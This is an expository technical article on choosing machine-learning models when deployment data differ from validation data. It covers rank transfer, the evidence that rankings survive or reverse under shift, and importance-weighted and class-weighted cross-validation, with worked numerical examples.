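Analysts use validation scores to estimate how well a model will perform and to choose among candidates. Distribution shift can make the estimates wrong, but it makes the choice wrong only if it changes which candidate is best. For example, if a new hospital's scans are blurrier and every candidate's error rate rises by ten points, all the validation scores are too optimistic, but the candidate with the best score is still the best one to deploy.

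Under covariate shift, two candidates $f$ and $g$ keep their expected losses $r_f(x)$ and $r_g(x)$ at each input, so the difference in their deployment risks is

$$R_Q(f) - R_Q(g) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\big[r_f(x) - r_g(x)\big].$$

If $f$ has lower loss than $g$ at every input, the difference is negative for every $Q$, so no covariate shift can reverse their order. The order can reverse only if $f$ has lower loss on some inputs and $g$ on others.

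Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, call the agreement between the two orders rank transfer. They measure it as the Spearman correlation, which compares only ranks, between the candidates' validation and deployment losses. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and a value near 0 means the validation order does not help predict the deployment order. If rank transfer is negative, candidates that look good in validation tend to do badly in deployment. The correlation covers the whole list, but selection depends only on the top, so a value below 1 does not affect the choice if only the poor candidates change places.

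### Two classifiers that change places

Suppose a clinic compares two diagnostic models on data with equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Model A detects 90% of sick people (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 70% of healthy people (its specificity). Model B has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. Prior probability shift leaves these rates unchanged, so at prevalence $\pi$ the accuracies are

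$$\text{A: } 0.90\pi + 0.70(1-\pi), \qquad \text{B: } 0.60\pi + 0.95(1-\pi).$$

| Prevalence | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80.0% | 77.5% |
| 45% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| 10% | 72.0% | 91.5% |

A is more accurate than B only when prevalence is above $0.25/0.55 \approx 45\%$. A scores higher in validation, but where 10% of people are sick, it is 19.5 percentage points less accurate than B. Subtracting the same safety margin from both scores would not help, because A's accuracy falls by 8 points and B's rises by 14. The clinic can avoid the mistake by recording sensitivity and specificity separately and recalculating accuracy for the prevalence it expects.

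Accuracy also weights a missed case and a false alarm equally. At 10% prevalence, A misses 1% of all patients and raises false alarms on 27%, while B misses 4% and raises false alarms on 4.5%. A is still the better choice if a missed case does more than 7.5 times as much harm as a false alarm.

### Evidence that rankings survive

The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure, using photographs from the same website with similar upload dates and giving labellers the same instructions. The classifiers' accuracy was still about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set.

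The order of the models hardly changed. The original winner came third and the original fourth came first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images, so choosing the original winner cost nothing measurable. AlexNet, a much older network, was 64th on both lists. A straight line described the relation well:

$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%.$$

A lead of five points on the original images thus became a lead of about 5.5 points on the new ones.

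The later models lost less accuracy than the earlier ones. Overfitting to the much-reused test set should have had the opposite effect, because researchers had had more chances to tune the later models on it. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover almost the original accuracies by keeping only the easiest images they had collected.

Miller, Taori and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and many other shifts in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They measured how close the relationship between validation accuracy and deployment accuracy was to a straight line, after stretching the scale near 0% and 100%. The satellite and wildlife images below come from WILDS, a collection of data sets with shifts from real applications.

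| New test data | $R^2$ of the line |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, rebuilt | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), rebuilt | 0.997 |
| Satellite images from later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| The same photographs, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 with random noise added to each pixel | 0.44 |

Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple case. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between their centres by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

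$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and the discrepancy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier uses, so the random movement barely affects it. The rest of the shift affects all the classifiers in the same way. With $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, accuracies of 95% and 90% become 87.5% and 81.5%, and the order survives.

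The argument fails if an adversary chooses the direction after seeing the classifiers, or if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues tested the effect of shape by adding noise with the same correlations between pixels as the images. This raised the $R^2$ from 0.44 to 0.93.

A high $R^2$ between validation and deployment accuracy is less reassuring when the candidates have similar validation accuracies, as they usually do at the end of a search. Suppose validation accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points across models, and deployment accuracy follows a line with a slope of 1, with normally distributed deviations that have a standard deviation of 1 point. The $R^2$ is 0.99, but two candidates half a point apart in validation will swap order in deployment 36% of the time. When they do, the model that did better in validation is on average only about a point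 worse in deployment, so the choice matters little.

### Underspecification: equal scores, different behaviour

One WILDS data set, Camelyon17, did not fit the pattern at all. The task is to detect tumours in tissue images, and the deployment images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on held-out images from the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital.

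In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution and nothing in the procedure determines which one it returns. They distinguish this from a conflict between the training data and the intended use, such as a misleading feature that any accurate model would have to rely on. Retraining should reproduce a defect caused by such a conflict every time, whereas models retrained with an underspecified procedure may each have different defects.

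To measure the effect, they trained the same network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best of the 50 networks would be about five points above average on pixelated images. Ordinary test accuracy did not help to identify that network, since the confidence intervals for the correlations all included zero. Chance could explain the small differences in accuracy on ordinary images, so validation could not rank the networks meaningfully.

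D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a model that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random seed of the last training stage. The versions performed similarly on the four camera types in the training data, but their AUROCs varied more on a fifth type. Two versions with nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, but the extra variation was significant in a test that accounted for the sample size.

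In such a case, choosing by validation score is no better or worse than choosing at random, and a larger validation set from the same source would not help. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check directly for a behaviour the application requires. For the retinal model, the developer could leave images from one type of camera out of training and use them to choose among versions with equal validation scores.

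### Evidence that rankings reverse

Cieslak and Chawla (2007), in *Detecting Fractures in Classifier Performance*, warned that cross-validation ranks classifiers poorly when the data are a biased sample. They removed the quarter or half of test cases with the highest values of one feature and compared four classifiers on nine data sets. They tested whether accuracy differed between validation and test data, and a difference alone does not show that the ranking changed. But support vector machines and naive Bayes seemed more sensitive to the bias than decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, which could change the ranking.

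Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) provide stronger evidence in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. On Camelyon17, they started from ten pretrained networks and refitted the last layer of each with different random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the refitted versions with higher validation accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital. The differences in validation accuracy were small, but they became much larger with a training method that pushes models to rely on different features.

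A feature that is helpful in training and misleading in deployment can cause such a reversal. Suppose a model that goes by an object's shape is right on 85% of images everywhere. The background identifies the object correctly in 95% of training images but only 30% of deployment images. A model that goes by the background on a random share $s$ of images, and by shape on the rest, has an accuracy of

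$$0.85 + 0.10s \ \text{ in validation} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.85 - 0.55s \ \text{ in deployment.}$$

Among candidates that differ only in $s$, rank transfer is −1, and validation picks the worst one.

Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed reversals because of how those studies chose their models. When Teney's group kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared, leaving only what looked like variation between models at the new hospital. Different architectures often learn similar features, so comparing many of them may reveal little. The clearest reversals on Camelyon17 came from a method designed to produce unusual models, which an ordinary search might never include. But the group also found reversals to some extent on four of five other data sets, using only standard training methods. On two of these, photographs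 of birds and research papers sorted by topic, validation was a poor guide both to which method to use and to when to stop training.

The disagreement is therefore largely about which candidate models and shifts are typical. If the candidates differ mainly in how well they learn the same features, the one that learns them better tends to perform better on both the original and the shifted data, but if they use different features, the best model depends on which features still predict the outcome after the shift.

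*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that mislabelled training data can also reverse the order when the inputs contain many features unrelated to the label. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which tests methods for predicting how models will perform after a shift, found that the predictions failed on groups of cases defined by spurious correlations, meaning associations with the label that hold in training but not generally. In a comparison within seven image categories, without strong spurious correlations, the average rank correlations between the predicted and actual orders were between 0.64 and 0.79.

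### Which shifts change the order?

Nagarsekar and colleagues studied this question in chemistry and biology. For each task they did 20 or 30 runs, and in each run they trained 48 small neural networks with different learning rates, sizes and other settings. They removed networks that made constant predictions or in which more than half the units had become permanently inactive.

| Task | Deployment cases | Rank transfer |
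|---|---|---|
| Two molecular properties | Random cases, or molecules with new core structures | 0.44 to 0.77 |
| Response of cancer cells to drugs | New drugs | 0.19 |
| Activity of an enzyme, amylase | Variants changed at other positions | 0.01 |
| Fitness of variants of protein cores | Variants fitter than any in training | −0.10 |

New molecules alone did not make validation useless for choosing a model. In one setup, the validation molecules resembled the training molecules and the deployment molecules had new core structures, yet rank transfer was 0.72. In another test, a gradual move towards unfamiliar molecules raised the selected model's squared error on one of the properties from 0.35 to 0.83. Rank transfer fell only from 0.52 to 0.40, and choosing a model by validation still beat choosing one at random.

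The protein-core task differs because every variant in deployment is fitter than every variant in training, so the networks must extrapolate. The networks that did best in deployment typically had twice the learning rate and four times the width of those that validation selected. Validation was barely better than choosing at random. The median squared error was 22.9 for the selected networks, 23.0 for a random choice and 20.6 for the best available.

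The amylase result is harder to interpret, because the filter left a median of only 11 of the 48 networks. With all the networks included, rank transfer was −0.75. Many networks had collapsed, making nearly the same prediction for every variant. These did badly in validation but had low squared errors in deployment, where hardly any network beat a constant guess.

In a further test, Nagarsekar and colleagues moved the drug-response cases that were hard for all the networks into deployment and the easy ones into validation. They expected selection to fail, but rank transfer rose from 0.19 to 0.83 in one run and 0.71 in another. The hard cases had raised every network's loss by a similar amount. This shows that harder data need not change the networks' ranking, although the split is no guide to real performance because it relied on knowing the networks' errors in advance.

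Results in engineering also depend on whether deployment requires extrapolation. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tuned eight methods that predict a range of values instead of a single number. They checked on seven data sets whether a larger gain over default settings in validation meant a larger gain on test data.

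| Test data | Correlation of gains | Tuned settings beat defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as training | 0.33 | 59% of cases |
| Different mix, overlapping with training | 0.40 | 58% |
| Conditions largely or wholly absent from training | 0.04 | 49% |

The last row includes predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data and the remaining life of engines with a new type of fault. These correlations pool different methods and data sets, so they are not directly comparable with rank transfer within one set of candidates. Tuning still had large effects under the hardest shifts, but validation did not predict whether it would help or hurt. Choosing a different kernel, the function that determines how quickly a model's predictions can vary between inputs, made one method's score 419% worse on data from ship engines and 60% better on data about heating buildings.

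### Why flatness did not rescue selection

When validation cannot rank the candidates, an analyst might examine the trained networks themselves. Researchers have long linked good generalisation to flatness, meaning that small changes to a network's weights barely raise its training loss. A standard measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Nagarsekar and colleagues also devised a measure that takes less computation, based on the size of the hidden units' outputs. They expected such measures to help most where rank transfer was lowest.

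The results contradicted this. On the protein-core task, choosing the flattest network by the Hessian measure gave a median squared error of 25.3, worse than a random choice. Combining the cheaper measure with validation gave a median of 23.5, and the combination did worse than validation alone in 20 of 30 runs and better in five. On the molecular tasks, where validation already worked, the cheaper measure alone did about as well as validation.

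One reason is that such measures aim to predict the generalisation gap, while selection depends on the total:

$$\text{deployment loss} = \text{training loss} + \text{generalisation gap}.$$

A network with a training loss of 0.10 and a gap of 0.30 between training and test loss has a test loss of 0.40. A network with a training loss of 0.35 and a gap of 0.10 has a test loss of 0.45. Choosing the network with the smaller gap would therefore mean choosing the worse one, even if the gap were measured perfectly.

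Flatter networks can also perform worse in deployment. Among networks of the same size on the protein-core task, sharper ones had lower deployment error, with a rank correlation of −0.76. On the amylase task before filtering, the measure that takes less computation beat validation in all 20 runs, but it did so by selecting networks in which typically 99.8% of the units were inactive. These networks predicted almost the same value for every input, so they were useless for finding better enzymes. Nagarsekar and colleagues advise checking for such collapse before crediting any measure that favors simple models. They tested only small networks without pretraining, so flatness might be more useful for other models.

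### A method is incomplete without its selection rule

Some training methods learn from several domains, such as hospitals or styles of image, and aim to do well in a domain that is absent from training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that such a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. Choosing settings is itself a learning problem, and without cases from the new domain it requires an assumption about how that domain relates to the old ones. If a paper doesn't include the rule for choosing settings, readers cannot tell whether its authors tuned the method on the test domain.

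Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed called DomainBed to compare nine methods on seven image datasets. They hid one domain at a time, trained each method on the others with 20 random settings, and chose a model by each of three rules. The table gives the average accuracy in the hidden domain for ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over the pooled data.

| Data used to choose the settings | Assumption | All seven data sets | Without Colored MNIST |
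|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the training domains | The new domain resembles the old ones | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Whole training domains, held out in turn | Old and new domains come from one population of domains | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Labelled cases from the hidden domain | None, but it requires deployment labels | 68.9% | 70.7% |

Most of the apparent disadvantage of holding out whole domains comes from Colored MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label differently in each domain. It has only three domains, so with one hidden and another held out, each trial model trains on a single domain. On the other six data sets, the two rules that need no deployment labels differ by less than a point. An analyst who holds out whole hospitals to get a realistic error estimate therefore probably loses little by also using those scores to choose the model.

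The rule for choosing settings can determine which method appears better. Invariant risk minimisation is designed to learn features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. On Colored MNIST, it scored 51.8% and ordinary training scored 52.0% when settings were chosen using the training domains. When settings were chosen using the hidden domain, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. Tuning on the hidden domain therefore gave invariant risk minimisation a lead of nearly 12 points, which users without labelled deployment data could not expect to reproduce.

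Under each of the three rules, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Choosing models on deployment data worked better than validating in the training domains, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not conclude that validating in the training domains is the right rule. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, choosing on deployment data raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 47.2% to 52.7%.

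### Choosing with a few deployment labels

A small labelled sample from deployment can be enough to choose a model even when it is too small to estimate the error rate precisely. In the clinic with 10% prevalence, B would score higher than A on 50 labelled patients about 99% of the time, assuming the two models' errors are independent within each class. The margin of error for B's accuracy would still be about 8 percentage points.

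Choosing between models with similar accuracy takes far more labels. If one model is right one percentage point more often, and exactly one of the two is right on 10% of cases, picking the better one 95% of the time takes about 2,700 cases. A small sample is most useful when the candidates could differ greatly, as they did on Camelyon17. As with any validation set, an analyst who searches through many settings on the same small sample will overfit it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore allowed each method only 20 evaluations on the hidden domain.

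An analyst who cannot get labels for deployment cases but knows how the distribution has changed can sometimes use old labelled cases instead. Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts*, resample old cases to imitate the new distribution and list model selection under covariate shift among the uses of their test.

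## Reweighting validation errors to match deployment

Under covariate shift, old labelled cases still show how labels depend on inputs, but they come in the wrong proportions. An analyst who has unlabelled inputs from deployment can correct the proportions by giving each validation error an importance weight, which is the deployment density of the input divided by its training density:

$$w(x) = \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

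Sugiyama and colleagues introduced this method in 2007 as importance-weighted cross-validation (IWCV). The folds and the fitted models are the same as in ordinary CV, and only the averaging changes:

$$\mathrm{IWCV}_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|T_j|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T_j} w(x)\,\ell\big(y, f_{-j}(x)\big).$$

### Why the weights remove the bias

As in the proof for ordinary CV, a held-out case is a fresh draw from $P$ for the model $f_{-j}$ fitted without it. Its expected weighted loss is

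$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(x)\,\ell\big] = \sum_x P(x)\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\ell\big(y, f_{-j}(x)\big).$$

$$= \sum_x Q(x)\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\ell\big(y, f_{-j}(x)\big)$$

*Coverage.* The two copies of $P(x)$ cancel only if $P(x)$ is above zero wherever $Q(x)$ is, so every kind of deployment case must have some chance of appearing in the training data.

$$= \sum_x Q(x)\sum_y Q(y\mid x)\,\ell\big(y, f_{-j}(x)\big) = R_Q(f_{-j})$$

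*Unchanged label relation.* This step replaces $P(y\mid x)$ with $Q(y\mid x)$, and under covariate shift the two are equal.

The reweighted CV error, averaged over training sets and held-out cases, is $R(n-1)$ for leave-one-out CV and $R(n-n/k)$ for $k$ equal folds, just as for ordinary CV without shift. This holds for any loss, model or fitting method. Unlike earlier corrections for model selection under covariate shift, reweighting covers classification.

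In the example where region A's share of cases falls from 90% to 50%, the weights are $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ for A and $0.5/0.1 = 5$ for B. The weighted error rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.56 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 5 \times 20\% = 1\% + 10\% = 11\%,$$

which is the true error rate in deployment. The price is precision, because a tenth of the cases now carry half of the total weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

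$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is 360 for 1,000 cases in this example. Even that is generous, because the formula looks only at the weights and ignores the losses. Most of the errors happen in B, where the weights are large, so the standard error of the weighted estimate is about 2.2 percentage points. About 200 labelled deployment cases would give the same precision. An estimate of 11% with that much noise is still far more useful than a precise 3.8%.

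### Choosing models with weighted validation

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy for choosing between models, so Sugiyama and colleagues also tested how well IWCV selects them. In their regression experiment, the label followed a wavy curve plus noise. The training inputs were centred on 1, and the deployment inputs were centred on 2 with half the spread. They fitted straight lines by least squares and gave each training case the weight $w(x)^\lambda$, where $\lambda = 0$ means no weighting and $\lambda = 1$ means full weighting. They used validation to choose among 11 values of $\lambda$, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times with 150 training cases each time.

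| How $\lambda$ was chosen | Mean test error |
|---|---|
| Best possible choice for each sample | 0.069 |
| Ten-fold IWCV | 0.077 |
| Ordinary ten-fold CV | 0.356 |

Ordinary CV favours the line that fits best around 1, where most training cases are, but that line is badly wrong around 2. Noise alone contributes 0.0625 to every figure, so IWCV came close to the minimum. The 150 cases had an effective sample size of only about ten by the formula above, but that was enough because the candidates differed so much.

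The benefit was smaller in a classification experiment with 500 training cases. The error rate was 13.2% with ordinary CV, 10.8% with IWCV and 9.0% with the best choice. Both experiments used the true weights. Estimating the weights from unlabelled inputs made little difference, but estimation is easy with one or two input variables and smooth densities.

The researchers also tested IWCV on brain-computer interfaces, where a classifier reads electrical signals from the scalp to tell which of two movements a person intends. These signals drift between sessions. The researchers used 14 data sets from five people. Each data set had 280 training cases from one session, and they estimated the weights from unlabelled signals in the first half of a later session. IWCV had a lower error rate than ordinary CV on three data sets and the same rate on the other 11. But the three improvements were between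 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points on 112 test cases, or only about one case each.

The classifier chosen by IWCV was better than one fitted without weights on five data sets and worse on one. On three of those five, ordinary CV found an equally good setting. The results therefore support weighting the training cases more clearly than they support weighting the validation errors.

### Estimating the weights

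Analysts rarely know $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$, but they can estimate the ratio from two samples of inputs without any labels. One way is to pool the samples and train a classifier to predict which one each input came from. If $s(x)$ is the predicted probability that an input came from deployment, Bayes' rule gives

$$w(x) = \frac{n_P}{n_Q}\cdot\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)},$$

where $n_P$ and $n_Q$ are the sizes of the training and deployment samples. With 1,000 inputs from each, region B contains 100 training inputs and 500 deployment inputs. The classifier should therefore learn $s = 5/6$ there, and the formula returns the correct weight of 5.

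Another approach is to estimate the deployment and training densities separately and divide the first by the second. This works badly with many input variables, because density estimates need far more data as variables are added, and division magnifies the errors wherever the training density is small. Direct methods estimate the weights without estimating either density. Kernel mean matching, for example, chooses weights to match the averages of many functions of the inputs between the weighted training sample and the deployment sample.

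Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, proposed a direct method called KLIEP. It builds the weight function as a sum of smooth bumps centred on deployment inputs and chooses their heights to solve

$$\max_{\hat w \ge 0}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n_Q}\log \hat w(x'_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n_P}\sum_{i=1}^{n_P}\hat w(x_i) = 1,$$

where $x'_i$ are deployment inputs and $x_i$ training inputs. The objective pushes the weights up where deployment cases lie, and the constraint forces them down elsewhere.

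The width of the bumps matters a great deal, but IWCV can't be used to choose it because IWCV needs the weights before it can score anything, and ordinary CV gives a biased score. KLIEP instead chooses the width by cross-validating its own objective on held-out deployment inputs, which requires no labels.

The 2008 paper compares the methods on nine data sets with 100 training cases each, using the estimated weights for both fitting and model selection. The table gives test errors relative to those obtained without weights.

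| Source of the weights | Average | Range over data sets |
|---|---|---|
| KLIEP | 0.95 | 0.86–0.99 |
| Kernel mean matching, good width | 0.98 | 0.86–1.12 |
| Kernel mean matching, poor width | 1.20 | 0.87–1.95 |
| Classifier | 1.07 | 0.90–1.38 |
| Two separate density estimates | 1.07 | 0.87–1.22 |

Badly estimated weights can do more harm than ignoring the shift. Even KLIEP's average gain was only 5% when its inventors tested it, and they deliberately used models of limited flexibility, which benefit most from weighting.

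Flexible models need less correction for covariate shift during fitting, but Sugiyama and colleagues point out that very flexible ones have high variance. An analyst must still choose how much flexibility to allow, and covariate shift biases the validation score used to make that choice.

### How the weights go wrong

**Regions with no training cases.** Suppose deployment cases are 40% from A, 40% from B and 20% from a region C that the training data do not cover. The weights for A and B are 0.44 and 4, and the weighted error is $0.4 \times 2\% + 0.4 \times 20\% = 8.8\%$. This counts every case in C as correct. Many analysts divide by the average weight, here 0.8, which gives 11% and assumes that the error rate in C equals the average over deployment cases from A and B. If the model errs on half the cases in C, the true error rate is 18.8%. An average weight below 1 would indicate that the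 training data miss part of the deployment distribution, but KLIEP hides this by constraining the average to exactly 1.

Xu and Tibshirani propose a method that does not need overlap. They fit a model, use it to simulate new labels for both the training and the deployment inputs, refit on the simulated training labels, and measure the error on the simulated deployment labels. They average this error over many simulations to get the estimate. In their experiments, the estimate tracked the true error under covariate shift much better than CV did. But the simulated labels in region C come from the fitted model, so the method can't detect whether the model is wrong there.

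If instead only 0.1% of training cases come from B, but half of deployment cases do, the weight for B is 500. In 37% of samples of 1,000 cases, no case from B appears and the weighted error is about 1%. In the other samples, each error on a case from B adds 50 percentage points to the weighted error. IWCV is still unbiased, since these estimates average 11%, but no single estimate is useful.

Large weights also arise when many inputs each shift slightly. If ten independent, normally distributed inputs each move by half a standard deviation, the effective sample size falls by a factor of $e^{10 \times 0.25} \approx 12$, so 1,000 cases are equivalent to about 80. With 20 such inputs, they are equivalent to about seven.

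If the analyst underestimates B's share of deployment cases as 30%, the weights become 0.78 and 3, and the estimated error is 7.4% instead of 11%. Selection on something unrecorded, such as a loan officer's impression of an applicant, is a more serious problem because no weights computed from the recorded inputs can correct for it.

**Concept shift.** If one in ten labels in A also flips after training, the deployment error is 15.8%. IWCV still gives 11% because the flips don't change the inputs, so the weights stay the same.

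### Flattening, capping and averaging

Analysts often limit large weights by capping them or by raising all the weights to a power $\lambda$ below 1. The effects in the two-region example, with each estimate divided by the sum of the weights, are as follows.

| Weights | Estimated error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| None ($\lambda = 0$) | 3.8% | 1,000 |
| Square root ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 6.5% | 800 |
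| Capped at 2 | 7.1% | 723 |
| Full ($\lambda = 1$) | 11.0% | 360 |

The intermediate rows give precise estimates, but for populations on which the model will not be used. Taking square roots of the weights, for instance, gives the error rate for a population with a quarter of its cases in B. That may be a reasonable compromise when fitting a model, where a slightly wrong target can do less harm than a noisy fit. It is harder to justify in validation, which aims to estimate error on the deployment population, though it may help in choosing among candidate models if the full weights are very unstable. Sugiyama and colleagues recommend slight flattening for that purpose but note that it adds another parameter to set.

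For fitting, the best $\lambda$ depends on the noise, the size of the shift and how wrong the model is. Instead of picking one value, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a linear model at each of several values of $\lambda$ and average the fitted models. They choose each model's share of the average by minimising the sum of two terms. The first is the average squared difference, over deployment inputs, between the averaged model's predictions and those of the fully weighted model. The second is a penalty for noise that the two models share.

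The fully weighted model is the reference because it approaches the best line for deployment as data accumulate. Without the penalty, the procedure would return that model despite its noise. If the linear model is wrong, the average's error beyond the noise approaches that of the best possible average of the candidates as the sample grows. If the linear model is correct and the penalty grows with the sample, the shares concentrate on fits with little or no weighting. Both results require conditions, including an upper limit on the true weights.

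Zhang and colleagues tested the method on American birth records, using models fitted to births in 2016 to predict birth weight in 2024. The table shows how much each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in each of 1,000 repetitions, in hundredths of a square kilogram.

| Method | 50 labelled records | 200 labelled records |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over $\lambda$ | 1.03 | 0.051 |
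| One $\lambda$ chosen by IWCV | 1.10 | 0.070 |
| No weighting | 1.12 | 0.088 |
| Full weighting, capped at the 90th percentile | 1.42 | 0.097 |
| Full weighting | 1.42 | 0.099 |

Averaging did best, and full weighting did worse than no weighting, but the differences were small. Even with 50 records, averaging beat full weighting by only 0.004 square kilograms, while the variance of birth weights is roughly 0.25 square kilograms. The method also doesn't replace weighted validation, because it produces a fitted model without estimating its error.

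### When the class frequencies have changed

If the share of positives moves from $p$ to $q$ under prior probability shift, accuracy changes by

$$(q-p)\,(\text{sensitivity} - \text{specificity}),$$

so ordinary CV gives the right accuracy only if the two rates are equal. Sugiyama and colleagues point out that IWCV still works if the weight depends on the label, $w(y) = Q(y)/P(y)$. The derivation is the same with the roles of $x$ and $y$ exchanged, and the step that needed an unchanged $P(y\mid x)$ now needs an unchanged $P(x\mid y)$.

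Using the wrong kind of weight can give a worse error estimate than using none. The earlier symptom appears in 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones, and a simple rule classifies everyone with the symptom as sick. When 10% of people are sick, the rule gives false alarms in 9% of cases and misses sick people in 2%, for an error rate of 11%. When 40% are sick, the error rate is 14%. Class weights of 0.67 for healthy people and 4 for sick people recover this rate from the old errors, since $0.67 \times 9\% + 4 \times 2\% = 14\%$. Input weights give 21.6%, because they are correct only under covariate shift, where someone with the symptom would be no more likely to be sick than before.

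Class weights require the class frequencies in deployment, where there are no labels. A classifier's predictions can supply them. If a share $c$ of deployment cases get a positive prediction, then

$$c = q \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-q)(1-\text{specificity}), \qquad q = \frac{c - (1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

In the example, 38% of people now have the symptom, so $q = (0.38 - 0.10)/0.70 = 40\%$. Dividing by 0.70 magnifies chance variation, so with 100 unlabelled people, the standard error of $c$ is about 5 points and that of $q$ about 7. If the classifier is barely better than guessing, the denominator is near zero and the estimate is useless. More elaborate methods compare the whole distribution of predicted probabilities with the distributions expected from each class.

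Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025), in *Transductive Model Selection Under Prior Probability Shift*, use such estimates to choose a model separately for each deployment set. They have in mind an epidemic in which patients arrive in batches and the share of infected people changes quickly. The procedure is:

1. Train all the candidates once on the old labelled data and keep them.
2. When an unlabelled batch arrives, estimate its class frequencies.
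3. For each candidate, estimate how many cases of each true class received each prediction. This means solving linear equations that combine the class frequencies, the candidate's predictions on the batch and its error rates on held-out labelled data.
4. Calculate each candidate's accuracy from those estimates and label the batch with the best one.

Reweighting was tested on more than two dozen public data sets with four types of classifier. Each data set was used to build 1,000 batches of 100 cases, with class frequencies drawn uniformly from all possible mixes. Average accuracy was 77.1% with reweighting, compared with 74.5% when ordinary validation chose a single model for all batches. The two methods performed about equally when the shift was small, and the gap widened as the shift grew. Results varied widely across data sets. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.9% on German credit records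 but fell from 42.3% to 34.9% on wine quality.

The design favours the method, because the batches contain pure prior probability shift and many have extreme class frequencies. Many of the candidates also differed in how heavily they weighted each class during training, so choosing among them partly amounts to moving the decision boundary to suit the batch. Adjusting the boundary of a single good model might achieve much of the same improvement, but Volpi and colleagues did not test this.

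### Target-weighted cross-validation

The spatial method of Brenning and Suesse uses weights to match the tests to the map in distance from the training samples as well as in environmental conditions. They describe each validation test $T_i$ and each point on the map by a few categories, such as five classes of population density and several classes of distance. They then look for weights that sum to 1 and satisfy

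$$\sum_i w_i\, g(T_i) = m,$$

where $g(T_i)$ records the categories of test $i$ and $m$ holds the share of the map in each category. The estimated risk is the weighted sum of the losses.

Survey statisticians find such weights by raking, which adjusts one characteristic at a time. Suppose 60% of the tests are urban but only 10% of the map is. The analyst multiplies the urban weights by 1/6 and the rural ones by 2.25. This changes the mix of distances, so the analyst then rescales the near and far tests to match the map, which slightly shifts the urban share. The analyst repeats both steps until the urban share and the distances both match. Raking needs far less data than estimating a full density ratio because it matches each characteristic separately rather than every combination. Some bias can remain if the error depends on a particular combination, such as rural points far from any sample.

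Reweighting validation errors cannot account for conditions that were never tested. When samples are clustered, ordinary folds contain few test points far from the training data, so Brenning and Suesse remove the training samples around each test point.

They checked the method in a simulation with 200 samples from a square region where the noise variance rose fourfold from west to east. The samples were either scattered at random, grouped in ten clusters, or concentrated towards one end of the region. Ordinary CV underestimated the error for the clustered and lopsided samples, and CV with spatial blocks tended to overestimate it. Weighting by distance alone removed the bias only for the clustered samples. Target weighting was nearly unbiased in all three designs, and so was IWCV when it used the same tests and descriptions. This suggests that good tests and relevant descriptions matter more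 than the way the weights are calculated.

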